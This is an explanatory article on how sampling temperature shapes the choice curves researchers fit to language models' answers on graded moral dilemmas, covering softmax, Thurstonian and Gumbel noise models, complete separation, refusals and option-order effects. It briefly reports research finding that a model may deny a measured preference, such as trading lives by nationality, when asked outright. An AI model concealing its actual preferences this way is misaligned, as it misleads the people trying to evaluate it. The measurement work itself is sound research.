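# Sampling temperature and the meaning of noise in language models' value choices

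## How sampled answers to graded dilemmas become a choice curve

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how much chance enters into the text a large language model produces. Software developers mostly use it to make prose more predictable or more varied, but it also matters in research that tries to measure what language models value. Researchers usually give a model a dilemma in which two values conflict, raise the stakes on one side step by step, ask the question many times at each step, and count the answers. The counts tend to form an S-shaped curve. Researchers use the curve's position to infer an exchange rate between the two values, and its steepness to infer something about how sharply the model separates them. The steepness is harder to interpret because much of the variation in the answers comes from the temperature setting.

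In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, in most experiments ten times per prompt at temperature one. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this ratio from a statistical fit to many one-letter answers rather than asking GPT-4o for it directly, and they note that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. Judging the ratio therefore requires some understanding of how such a fit works.

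### From scores to an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call these scores logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

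pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. This is softmax at temperature one. Using any other temperature means dividing all the logits by that temperature before taking the exponential.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example. A customer-service agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials of these logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

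Nothing so far is random, because the network produces the same four numbers every time it is given the same input and the same arithmetic. The software must then pick a token, and there are two common ways to do this. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so this agent would look up the order on every run. This is what "temperature zero" means in practice, since the logits can't be divided by zero. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. The software lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. Under sampling, the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denies the request in about 2. With either method, the software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

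### A dilemma with rising stakes

In an invented example, someone has told a model something in confidence, and the model can protect n people from harm only by breaking that confidence. The experimenter asks the model to answer "keep" or "break", and for simplicity each answer is a single token. The experimenter poses the dilemma with n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A graded dilemma is a choice between two values that is repeated with higher stakes on one side each time.

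It helps to measure the stakes in doublings, x = log₂ n, so that x runs from 0 to 6. This treats the step from one person to two as equal to the step from 32 to 64, a modelling choice that isn't obviously right ethically. Mazeika and colleagues provide some precedent, as they fitted the utility of "N units" of a good to the logarithm of N and found that the curve often matched the models' choices very closely.

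Suppose now that the logit for "break" minus the logit for "keep" equals 1.5(x − 3). This difference is the logit gap. When the two answers share all the probability between them, softmax at temperature one reduces to

P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5(x − 3)))

The table below gives the resulting probabilities, with one invented run of ten answers at each n.

| People protected (n) | Stakes (x) | Logit gap | Probability of "break" | "Break" answers out of 10 |
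|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 8 |
| 32 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 10 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 10 |

A researcher who can only ask questions sees the last column and has to work back to the others.

Studies differ in what they grade. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) varies only how much someone loses by being honest. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies both severity and closeness in dilemmas about reporting someone, and takes the share of "report" answers in each of 16 conditions. A careful experimenter also swaps which option comes first, because some models tend to pick whichever option has a particular letter. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this order effect by averaging over both orders.

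### Reading the midpoint and the slope

Dividing the counts by ten gives proportions of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1. These points, plotted against x, are a rough picture of the choice curve, the probability of choosing one option at each level of the stakes. To summarise them, researchers usually fit a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − x₀)))

It has only two adjustable numbers. The midpoint x₀ is where the curve crosses 50%. The slope s is the number of logits by which the gap grows for each extra unit of stakes. (The height of the curve at any point, on this scale, is the logarithm of the odds, which statisticians confusingly also call a logit. For two answers under softmax at temperature one, the log odds and the logit gap are the same number, so the confusion does little harm here.)

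The standard way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood. A computer tries different pairs of x₀ and s and keeps the pair that makes the observed counts most probable. For the run in the table, that pair is x₀ = 3, or n = 8, and a slope s of about 1.83. The midpoint is exactly right, but the slope is steeper than the true value of 1.5, only because of chance in the sampling.

The standard error of a proportion from N independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, that is about 0.16 for ten answers and 0.05 for a hundred. So at n = 8, where the model is truly split, four or six "break" answers out of ten would be unremarkable, and even three or seven would not be very surprising. The fitted curve is more precise than any single point because it uses the answers from all seven levels. With ten answers per level, the standard error of the midpoint in this example is about a quarter of a doubling,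 which puts the exchange rate at roughly 6.7 to 9.6 people, and the standard error of the slope is about 0.34. With a hundred answers per level, the range narrows to about 7.6 to 8.5 people and the slope's standard error falls to 0.11.

Levels at the far ends of the curve help little in estimating its steepness. At n = 1, all ten answers are "keep" in about nine runs out of ten, and a much steeper curve would also give unanimous answers there. An experiment with levels only on the flat parts of the curve can show which side the model favours and little else. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits logistic curves with a shift and a scale to models' moral verdicts, and flags the fits with saturated sides. Where a fit supports only a sign, the paper draws a conclusion about direction but not size.

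In the example, the midpoint means that the model values keeping one confidence as much as protecting eight people. Mazeika and colleagues use a midpoint the same way when they offer models a choice between $1,000 now and some multiple of it between 1 and 60 months later. They fit a logistic function to the choices for each delay, and its midpoint is the future sum that the model treats as worth $1,000 today.

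The slope determines how quickly answers go from split to nearly unanimous as the number of people increases. At 1.5 logits per doubling, "break" reaches 75% at about 13 people. At 3 logits per doubling, it would reach 75% at about 10. Two models with the same exchange rate can therefore still produce very different mixes of answers.

Actual curves are less tidy. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both pictures and text on dilemmas that varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed in seven steps from 1:10 to 10:1. Most of the models produced S-shaped curves when the dilemmas were presented as text, and the team interpreted the slope as sensitivity to the numbers at stake. When the same dilemmas were presented as pictures, the curves often flattened. The curve for Meta's Llama 3.2 90B stayed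 between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. Even with text, it rose only from about 0.1 to 0.6, so a curve that must run from 0 to 1 fits it poorly. Researchers who study human perception have the same problem and add "lapse rates", parameters that let the fitted curve level off before it reaches 0 or 1.

Yang and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so random draws from a single prompt cannot explain those in-between shares. The shares presumably come from pooling results across 72 variants of nine dilemmas, since a model could choose to act in some of them and hold back in others. A choice curve can evidently slope gently even without sampling.

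### Thurstone's inconsistent observer

The method comes from psychophysics, which *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* defines as "the quantitative study of the discriminatory process". In a classic experiment, a person repeatedly lifts a standard weight and a comparison weight and says which is heavier, across a range of comparison weights. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone extended the approach in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* to things that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or opinions on disputed public issues.

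He began from the fact that an observer who compares the same two things on different occasions gives different answers. Thurstone took this to mean that a stimulus does not produce one fixed impression. The impression fluctuates around a typical value, and he named the width of the fluctuation the discriminal dispersion. On any one occasion the observer prefers whichever item happens to make the stronger impression at that moment. In *Psychophysical Analysis* he wrote the relation as

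Sₖ − Sₐ = Xₖₐ √(σₖ² + σₐ²)

where the S terms are the typical impressions of items k and a, the σ terms are their dispersions, and Xₖₐ is the proportion of "k over a" judgments after conversion to standard deviations of a bell curve (a proportion of 75% becomes 0.674). The useful consequence is that a given distance between two items yields a more lopsided vote when the dispersions are small. A steep curve means a person who discriminates well.

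Thurstone gave an example of how a curve's steepness can change while its position stays the same. He thought practice probably shrinks the dispersions without moving the typical values. Two lights would look about as bright to a practised laboratory subject as to a beginner, but the practised subject would tell them apart more reliably.

Economists call models of this kind random utility models. Each option's value has a fixed part and a random part, and the option with the larger total is chosen. Mazeika and colleagues fit Thurstone's version, in which the random part follows a bell curve, to language models. A logistic choice curve comes from a slightly different random part, but after rescaling it differs from Thurstone's choice curve by at most about one percentage point, so the choice between them matters little.

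Researchers who study people still interpret the slope as he did. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* uses the same two-number logistic formula for judgments of size and treats s as the subject's sensitivity to differences in size. In *Attentional modulation of contamination sensitivity*, where people smell mixtures of odours, a flatter slope means a harder task or odours that are harder to separate. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models a person for whom information is costly. In its simulations, higher incentives steepen the fitted curve and leave its threshold roughly unchanged.

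### What the spread might mean in a model

It did not matter to Thurstone whether the fluctuating process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, but he placed it inside the observer, and no experimenter could set it to a chosen value. In the invented model, by contrast, the network computed the same logit gap of 1.5 on all ten occasions at n = 16. The two "keep" answers came from a pseudo-random number generator that ran afterwards, under a setting the user controls. Greedy decoding would have returned "break" all ten times. If a person's inconsistency comes from the person, but a model's comes from a procedure that someone else can adjust, what does the spread in the model's answers measure? There are several possible answers, and more than one may be true.

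- The spread may reflect the decoding setting and nothing about the model's values.
- It may show closeness of preference, with the two options scoring nearly level at those stakes.
- It may express uncertainty, in the sense that the model has no settled view of which answer is right and its probabilities track that doubt.
- It may come from several competing orderings of the two values, each firm in itself, with every sample landing on one of them.
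- It may be sensitivity to wording, which *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) measures by matching a model's answers to two versions of a prompt.
- It may include arithmetic error in the machine, because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the way a server batches requests and rounds numbers can shift the probabilities slightly before any sampling begins.

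## What temperature does to the curve in the simplest case

In the invented dilemma about keeping a confidence, the model has only two possible answers, "keep" and "break". Each is a single token, and the logit gap between them rises linearly with the stakes. No real model is this simple, but the effect of temperature in this example follows from a few lines of algebra, and researchers can use the result as a baseline for judging more complicated cases.

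### Dividing the gap by T

Because temperature T divides every logit, it also divides the difference between any two of them. If g is the logit gap in favour of "break", then

P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Let m be the stakes at which the gap is zero, and let b be the number of logits the gap gains for each extra unit of stakes, so that g = b(x − m). Substituting this gives

P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b/T)(x − m)))

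This is the logistic curve that researchers fit to counts of answers, with its midpoint at m and a slope of b/T. Doubling the temperature halves the slope, but the midpoint does not depend on T. In the running example, b is 1.5 and m is 3, which corresponds to eight people. The table gives the probability of "break" at four temperatures.

| People protected (n) | Logit gap | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
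|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 32 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

Changing the temperature raises the odds to a power. At n = 16 and temperature one, the odds in favour of "break" are about 4.5 to 1. Halving the temperature squares them, to about 20 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, about 2.1 to 1. The midpoint stays where it is because the odds there are 1 to 1, and one raised to any power is one.

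*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), a mathematical study of temperature, gives the general version of this rule. The probabilities at temperature T are the probabilities at temperature one, each raised to the power 1/T and then rescaled to sum to one. Someone who has the probabilities at temperature one can therefore work out the curve at any other temperature without the logits.

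We can measure how gradual the curve is by the distance between the stakes at which the probability of "break" reaches 25% and the stakes at which it reaches 75%. Those are odds of 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, so g/T must go from −ln 3 to ln 3, and the distance is 2T·ln 3/b. In the example, this is about 2.9 doublings at T = 2, so the model goes from mostly keeping the confidence to mostly breaking it between about 3 and 22 people. The distance falls to about 1.5 doublings at T = 1, between about 5 and 13 people, and to about 0.7 at T = 0.5, between about 6 and 10 people.

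### What stays put and what moves

Temperature never changes which answer is more likely at given stakes, because dividing a gap by a positive number can't change its sign. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of a model's logits that always preserves the top-ranked option. The midpoint, where the preferred side changes, therefore doesn't move, and neither does the exchange rate of one confidence to eight people.

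The ratio of two slopes also doesn't change with temperature, as long as both slopes are measured at the same temperature. Suppose the same model faces a second graded dilemma, about breaking a promise, where the gap grows by 3 logits per doubling. The promise curve is twice as steep as the first curve at both temperatures, with slopes of 3 and 1.5 at temperature one and 1.5 and 0.75 at temperature two.

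Buchanan and Foster (2026) rely on this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* to measure attitudes to financial risk. They ask a model to choose between two portfolios and assume that the logit gap depends on the differences in expected return and risk, each with its own slope. Their measure of risk aversion is the negative ratio of the two slopes, so the temperature cancels.

Ratios also have limits. A slope per doubling and a slope per dollar are in different units, so their ratio depends on how those units are defined. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates a similar steepness parameter to measure how closely a decision-maker's choices follow expected utility. It fixes the best consequence at 1 and the worst at 0 to give the parameter a definite scale, and even then it compares estimates of the parameter only within a single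 experimental design.

Any result expressed as a probability changes with temperature. Suppose a researcher says that a model "firmly" prefers to break the confidence once 90% of its answers agree. In the running example, the model reaches 90% at about 61 people when T = 2, at 22 when T = 1, and at 13 when T = 0.5. If one model is found to become firm at 22 people and another at 61, the difference could therefore come entirely from the temperature settings. Similarly, the statement "the model breaks the confidence 82% of the time when 16 people are at risk" is accurate only if the temperature is given.

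The slope scales exactly for the logistic curve but only approximately for a Thurstonian fit like the one Mazeika and colleagues use, which converts each proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. At n = 16, the 82% at temperature one becomes 0.91 standard deviations, and the 95% at temperature 0.5 becomes 1.67. Halving the temperature therefore multiplies the figure by 1.84 instead of 2. At n = 32 the factor is about 1.68. The bell curve has thinner tails than the logistic curve, so near-unanimous answers come out less extreme than they do in logits. How far a fitted slope departs from the simple rule depends on how many levels lie in the tails. A proportion of 50% still converts to zero, so the midpoint doesn't move with temperature when the levels are spread evenly around it, and stays roughly in place otherwise.

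Slopes from the two kinds of fit aren't directly comparable, even at the same temperature. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* notes that the noise in a logit model has a variance of about 1.6, which makes the model's coefficients larger by a factor of √1.6 than they would be with a variance of one.

### The same rule, written as noise

Drawing an answer from softmax probabilities sounds like a different procedure from a random utility model, which adds noise to each option's value and takes the larger total. But Buchanan and Foster prove that with the right noise the two produce exactly the same probabilities. Each token's total is

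Uᵢ = uᵢ + T·εᵢ

where uᵢ is the token's logit and the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. This distribution looks like a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a draw falls below e is exp(−exp(−e)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28. Temperature is the scale of the noise, so the standard deviation at temperature T is 1.28T.

For two answers the proof is short. "Break" wins when the noise on "keep" is less than the noise on "break" plus g/T. If the noise on "break" happens to be e, the chance of that is exp(−exp(−e − g/T)). The next step is to average this over all values of e, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−e)·exp(−exp(−e)). Writing t for exp(−e) turns the average into

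∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−g/T))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

which is the choice curve again. Buchanan and Foster carry out the same steps for a whole vocabulary.

At n = 16 the logit for "break" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "keep". At temperature one, the difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so "keep" ends up with the higher total in 18% of samples. At temperature 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.9 and "keep" wins in 5% of samples. At temperature two it is 3.6 and "keep" wins in 32%. A program could sample this way, by adding scaled Gumbel noise to all the logits and taking the largest, and nobody could tell from the answers that it had.

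Economists will recognise the formula as the conditional logit, which McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, applied to human choices. It has several independent origins. As McFadden recounts in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached it in 1959 from an axiom about probabilities, with no noise anywhere in the argument. The axiom holds roughly that the odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. Others then connected Luce's formula to random utility, and McFadden showed that if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, they must have this particular distribution to yield it. (He calls the distribution "Weibull", a name that now usually refers to something else, but his footnote gives the Gumbel formula.)

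The equivalence concerns only probabilities. McFadden points out that one person who draws a new utility function on every occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed utility functions, from which the experimenter picks one person at random. Both produce the same shares of answers. Likewise, the Gumbel formula does not establish that anything inside a language model fluctuates, and in the running example nothing does.

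### Why steepness alone can't separate preference from temperature

Two models with the same midpoint can produce identical answers for different reasons. Model A gains 1.5 logits per doubling and runs at temperature 1, while model B gains 3 logits per doubling and runs at temperature 2. Both have a slope of 1.5, so no number of answers will distinguish them. A fit to choices recovers only the ratio b/T, not the logit gain per doubling (b) or the temperature (T) separately. A steep curve may therefore mean that the model separates the two options sharply or that its temperature was set low.

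This is an old problem in the study of human choice. If every value and the noise are all multiplied by ten, the choices stay the same. In the teaching note *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire explains that researchers usually set the scale of the noise to one by convention and estimate everything else relative to it. He warns that the scale still exists even though it can't be estimated from the data, and that it matters when someone uses the choice model in a new setting. This warning applies well to language models. A curve estimated at temperature one will give wrong predictions for a product that runs the same model at 0.3, where the slope in the running example would be 5 instead of 1.5.

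The convention is harmless in work on people because nobody knows the true scale of the noise. With a language model, the experimenter has often set T and so can multiply the fitted slope by T to recover b. Buchanan and Foster suggest a related check, repeating the estimation at several fixed temperatures. If the simple case applies, slope times temperature should be the same each time, as in the example, where 0.75 × 2, 1.5 × 1 and 3 × 0.5 all equal 1.5. If the products differ by more than sampling error allows, something other than division by T is affecting the slope. The check isn't available when a provider hides the temperature or fixes it at an undisclosed value.

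The word "temperature" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Helzner notes that a softmax model fitted to someone's choices has its own temperature, the inverse of its steepness parameter, which is distinct from the sampling temperature in a language model's settings. The fitted temperature depends on both the sampling temperature and the preferences. In the running example, it equals T/b, or 0.67 when the sampling temperature is one.

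### Reading the gap directly

Thurstone could not observe the impressions he postulated, so he inferred the distances between them from how often his subjects disagreed with themselves. Researchers can skip this inference when a language model's weights are public. Buchanan and Foster run such a model once on each question and record the logits of the two answer labels. Repeating the question would add nothing because the logits would be the same, and they do not depend on the decoding temperature. For closed models that return only text, Buchanan and Foster sample repeatedly at temperature one, much as they would with human subjects.

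If a provider supplies log-probabilities, they work as well as logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that applying a temperature to either gives exactly the same result. For two answers, the logit gap is the log-probability of "break" minus the log-probability of "keep", both at temperature one.

In the ideal case, two questions would then be enough to determine the line. A gap of −1.5 logits at n = 4 and 1.5 at n = 16 gives a line that crosses zero at n = 8 and rises by 1.5 logits each time n doubles. In practice, an experimenter would want to test more values of n to check whether the points lie on a line. The method also requires the model to answer in a single token before writing any reasoning, so it applies only to snap judgments.

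Even a gap read straight from the network has no natural unit. A model with all its logits doubled behaves at temperature 1 exactly as the original does at temperature 0.5. Training sets the overall size of the logits along with everything else, so there is no reason to treat the original scale as the right one. Direct reading therefore separates b from the temperature setting, but it doesn't show whether 3 logits per doubling is a strong preference by a standard that would also apply to another model. Comparisons within one model are more reliable.

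### When the temperature reaches zero

As T falls, the curve gets steeper around the same midpoint. In the limit it becomes a step, with "keep" below eight people and "break" above. Greedy decoding gives the same result, provided that one of the two answers has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. The exception is an exact tie, as at n = 8 in the example. Bierlaire shows that tied options share the probability equally in the limit, whereas a greedy decoder has to return one of them, by whatever rule its programmers chose. Exact ties should be rare in practice, so suppose that the gap at n = 8 is slightly below zero. The model then answers "keep" at 1, 2, 4 and 8 people, and "break" at 16, 32 and 64.

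Fitting a logistic curve to these answers by maximum likelihood gives no best slope, because a steeper curve always fits better. Statisticians call this complete separation. With the midpoint halfway between the last "keep" and the first "break", and ten answers at each level, the probability of the data is about 0.0006 for a slope of 2, 0.20 for a slope of 5, 0.87 for 10, and 0.999 for 20. The fitting program stops when the improvements become too small to register and reports the slope it has reached, usually with a very large standard error. A program with a different stopping rule will report a different slope. The true value of b is still 1.5, but it can't be recovered from either program's output.

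The same problem arises wherever people fit a softmax. Helzner describes it for a decision-maker who picks the best option in every problem, which pushes the estimated sensitivity towards infinity. Engineers often tune the temperature of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, so that its confidence matches its accuracy on labelled test cases. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier gets every case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero. They think that in practice a perfect score more likely means the test set was too small, in which case the tuned classifier will be overconfident.

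The answers constrain the midpoint better than the slope, but they show only that the switch happens somewhere between 8 and 16 people. A fitting program will tend to report a midpoint of about 11.3 people, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, but this figure comes from the experimenter's choice of levels. In the example, the true midpoint is at the bottom of the interval.

Under greedy decoding, asking each question a hundred times doesn't help, because the extra answers are identical to the first ten. A finer grid does help locate the midpoint. The experimenter can ask about 12 people, then about 10 or 14, and so on. If the answer changes only once, three such questions are enough to find the exact whole number at which it changes. But the finer curve is still a step, so the experimenter still can't estimate the slope.

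Another remedy is to penalise extreme slopes, or equivalently to start from a prior, a stated expectation about which slopes are plausible. Helzner relies on a prior for this reason, and Mattei and Loureiro recommend either a mild penalty or a rule that the tuned classifier may not become more confident than the original. Both approaches make the fit finite, but for step data the slope comes mainly from the penalty. With ten greedy answers per level and a bell-shaped prior on the slope, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, the most probable slope is about 7. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 10 moves it to about 9. Keeping the narrower prior and adding nine more copies of each set of ten answers moves it to about 11. None of these is close to 1.5. A penalised fit is reasonable for preventing software failures and getting a realistic range for the midpoint, but its slope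 shouldn't be used to compare models.

Greedy decoding keeps the sign of each gap but discards its size, and the slope depends on that size. Recovering the slope therefore requires either the logits or log-probabilities, or sampling again at a temperature above zero.

The likelihood can also lack a maximum at a finite slope when the temperature is well above zero, as it does at temperature zero. In the running example at T = 0.5, with ten answers at each of the seven levels, this would happen in about 36% of experiments, because the answers would be mixed at n = 8 and unanimous at every other level. At T = 1 it happens in only about one experiment in 200. Unlike at temperature zero, more repeats solve the problem, because with a hundred answers per level a few dissenting ones will almost certainly appear at n = 4 or n = 16.

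Experimenters therefore face a trade-off when they can only sample. A lower temperature makes the midpoint easier to locate but the slope harder to estimate, since more of the levels return unanimous answers. With ten answers per level, the midpoint's standard error is roughly 0.39 doublings at T = 2, 0.26 at T = 1 and 0.18 at T = 0.5. Buchanan and Foster suggest a broad first wave of questions to find roughly where the model is split, and then a second wave concentrated near that point. The information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. By this measure, an answer at n = 8 gives about 23 times as much information as an answer at n = 64 when T = 1. The levels still need some spread, because answers at a single level can't reveal a slope.

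## Why the midpoint can move when temperature changes

In the running example, the midpoint stays at eight people at every temperature. This depends on these conditions: the model has exactly two possible answers, each answer is a single token, the model answers without reasoning first, every question has the same layout, and the software draws from the full set of probabilities. Real experiments rarely meet all of them, and some unmet conditions move the midpoint far enough to change which value a model appears to favour.

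### Several tokens for one answer

A model can usually write the same answer in more than one way. In many vocabularies, "break", "Break" and "break" with a leading space are different tokens. Suppose answer A has one token with a logit of 2.0, and answer B has two tokens with logits of 1.5 each. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39 for A and 4.48 for each B token, so P(A) = 7.39/(7.39 + 8.96) = 0.45. At T = 0.5, the exponentials are 54.6 and 20.1, so P(A) = 54.6/(54.6 + 40.2) = 0.58. Lowering the temperature flips the preferred answer from B to A, although the logits are the same.

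Temperature still doesn't change the ranking of individual tokens, so A's token stays in first place throughout. But an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the tokens that express it. Two middling probabilities can add up to more than a single larger one at a high temperature, and to less at a low temperature. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice tests, where a model may split its probability between "computer" and "PC" and so rank a wrong option above the right one.

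Buchanan and Foster give a formula for combining the tokens. Together, the tokens for one answer behave like a single token with the logit

T · ln Σᵣ exp(uᵣ/T)

where the uᵣ are their separate logits. For k tokens that all have logit u, this comes to u + T·ln k. Extra spellings therefore give an answer a bonus that grows with temperature. If "break" has a second, equally likely spelling in the running example, the gap becomes 1.5(x − 3) + T·ln 2, and the midpoint moves to x = 3 − T·ln 2/1.5. That is 6.8 people at T = 0.5, 5.8 at T = 1 and 4.2 at T = 2. The slope is still 1.5/T because both spellings gain at the same rate. If one of them became relatively more common as the stakes rose, the curve would change shape as well.

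An experimenter with access to log-probabilities can add up the probabilities of each option's spellings. To calculate the result at another temperature, the experimenter has to raise each token's probability to the power 1/T before adding. In the first example, adding first gives 0.45 for A against 0.55. Squaring those totals predicts that A wins 40% of the time at T = 0.5, but the true figure is 58%.

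*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) offers a quicker test. If all other strings together have less probability than the difference between the top two answers, alternative spellings can't change which answer wins. The test fails here because A's token leads the top B token by 0.18 (0.45 to 0.27), while the other B token also has 0.27. A prompt that passes at temperature one also passes at any lower temperature, because its top token has more probability than everything else combined, and raising all the probabilities to a power above one increases that lead. The test has to be repeated at higher temperatures.

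### Refusals and replies outside the menu

Suppose the model can also refuse. Let the logit be half the gap for "break", minus half the gap for "keep", and 0.5 for a refusal at every level of the stakes, so that refusals are most common where the model is most evenly split. At temperature one and n = 16, the model answers "break" 50% of the time, answers "keep" 11% of the time, and refuses the other 39%.

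The experimenter can drop refusals and calculate the share of "break" among the remaining answers, or include them in the total, which scores each refusal as "not break". An experimenter counting "keep" answers would instead score each refusal as "not keep". These choices give very different midpoints, shown here as numbers of people.

| Temperature | Refusals dropped | Scored as "not break" | Scored as "not keep" |
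|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 24.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 13.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |

At temperature one, the same replies give an exchange rate of 4, 8 or 16 people per confidence, depending on how refusals are counted. Only the rate that drops refusals stays the same at every temperature, because dropping them leaves just two possible answers.

Buchanan and Foster also drop invalid replies when they fit sampled choices. For models with public weights, they measured how much probability fell on the two option labels. Most models put nearly all of it there, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter on other tokens. The share on other tokens changes with temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, whether or not it is a valid answer, while a very high one spreads it over the whole vocabulary, of which the two labels are a tiny part. Some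 of these other tokens aren't refusals. A model trained to format its text may begin with an asterisk for bold type and then give its answer, so an experimenter who reads only the first token will miscount the reply.

Dropping refusals also loses data near the midpoint, where the data matter most. At T = 0.1 and n = 8 people, only about one reply in 75 is usable. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses at every number of people from 6 to 12, so the remaining answers show only that the midpoint is between 5 and 13.

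A refusal may be a considered third position, and if refusals are excluded, a model that usually declines looks as decided as one that always answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which uses language models to simulate survey respondents, leaves out people's non-answers and gives the models no option to abstain. This makes the two sets of answers comparable, but it can't show whether models and people decline equally often.

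The simplest check is to report the refusal rate at every level and temperature and to fit the curve twice, once counting refusals as "not break" and once dropping them. If the midpoint moves with temperature only in the first fit, the refusals explain the movement.

### Averaging over option order

Averaging over both orders, the usual remedy for an order effect, can distort the curve. Suppose the model in our running example gives the first option a premium of 2.5 logits. At n = 16, the underlying gap of 1.5 in favour of "break" becomes +4 when "break" comes first and −1 when it comes second. At temperature 1, the probabilities of "break" are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Under greedy decoding they are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5.

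A reader who saw only that 0.5 might conclude that the model is indifferent at 16 people. In fact it gives a firm answer every time, and the answer depends on the layout. The whole curve looks like this:

| People protected (n) | Gap, "break" first | Gap, "break" second | Average at T = 1 | Average, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −7.0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −5.5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
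| 8 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 64 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 1 |

The greedy curve has two steps, one at about 2.5 people and the other at about 25. Between them it is flat at 50%, so it has no single midpoint.

The midpoint stays at eight people at all temperatures above zero. Temperature doesn't move the midpoint of any average over two orders, even if the premium varies with the stakes, because two logistic probabilities average to exactly 0.5 only when their gaps are equal and opposite, and dividing both gaps by T doesn't change that. The slope at the midpoint does change. It is 0.08 logits per doubling at T = 0.5, 0.42 at T = 1 and 0.52 at T = 2. The model without an order premium had a slope of 1.5 at T = 1. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes the averaged curve steeper near the midpoint, the opposite of what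 dividing by T would suggest.

With more than two versions of a question, the midpoint can move unless the shifts are symmetric around their centre. Suppose there are three wordings, and one adds 3 logits in favour of "break" while the other two each subtract 1.5. The shifts average to zero, and at very high temperatures the pooled midpoint approaches eight people. It is 8.5 at T = 2, 10 at T = 1 and 12.4 at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding it is 16, where the other two wordings switch to "break". As the temperature falls, the pooled midpoint moves from the value set by the mean shift to the value set by the median shift.

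Unequal numbers of answers cause a similar problem. If half the replies in the "break"-second order are refusals and the experimenter pools the remaining replies, the other order gets twice the weight. In the table's example, the midpoint then falls to about 4 people at T = 1 and 2.5 under greedy decoding. The experimenter can prevent this by calculating a share for each order and then averaging the two shares equally.

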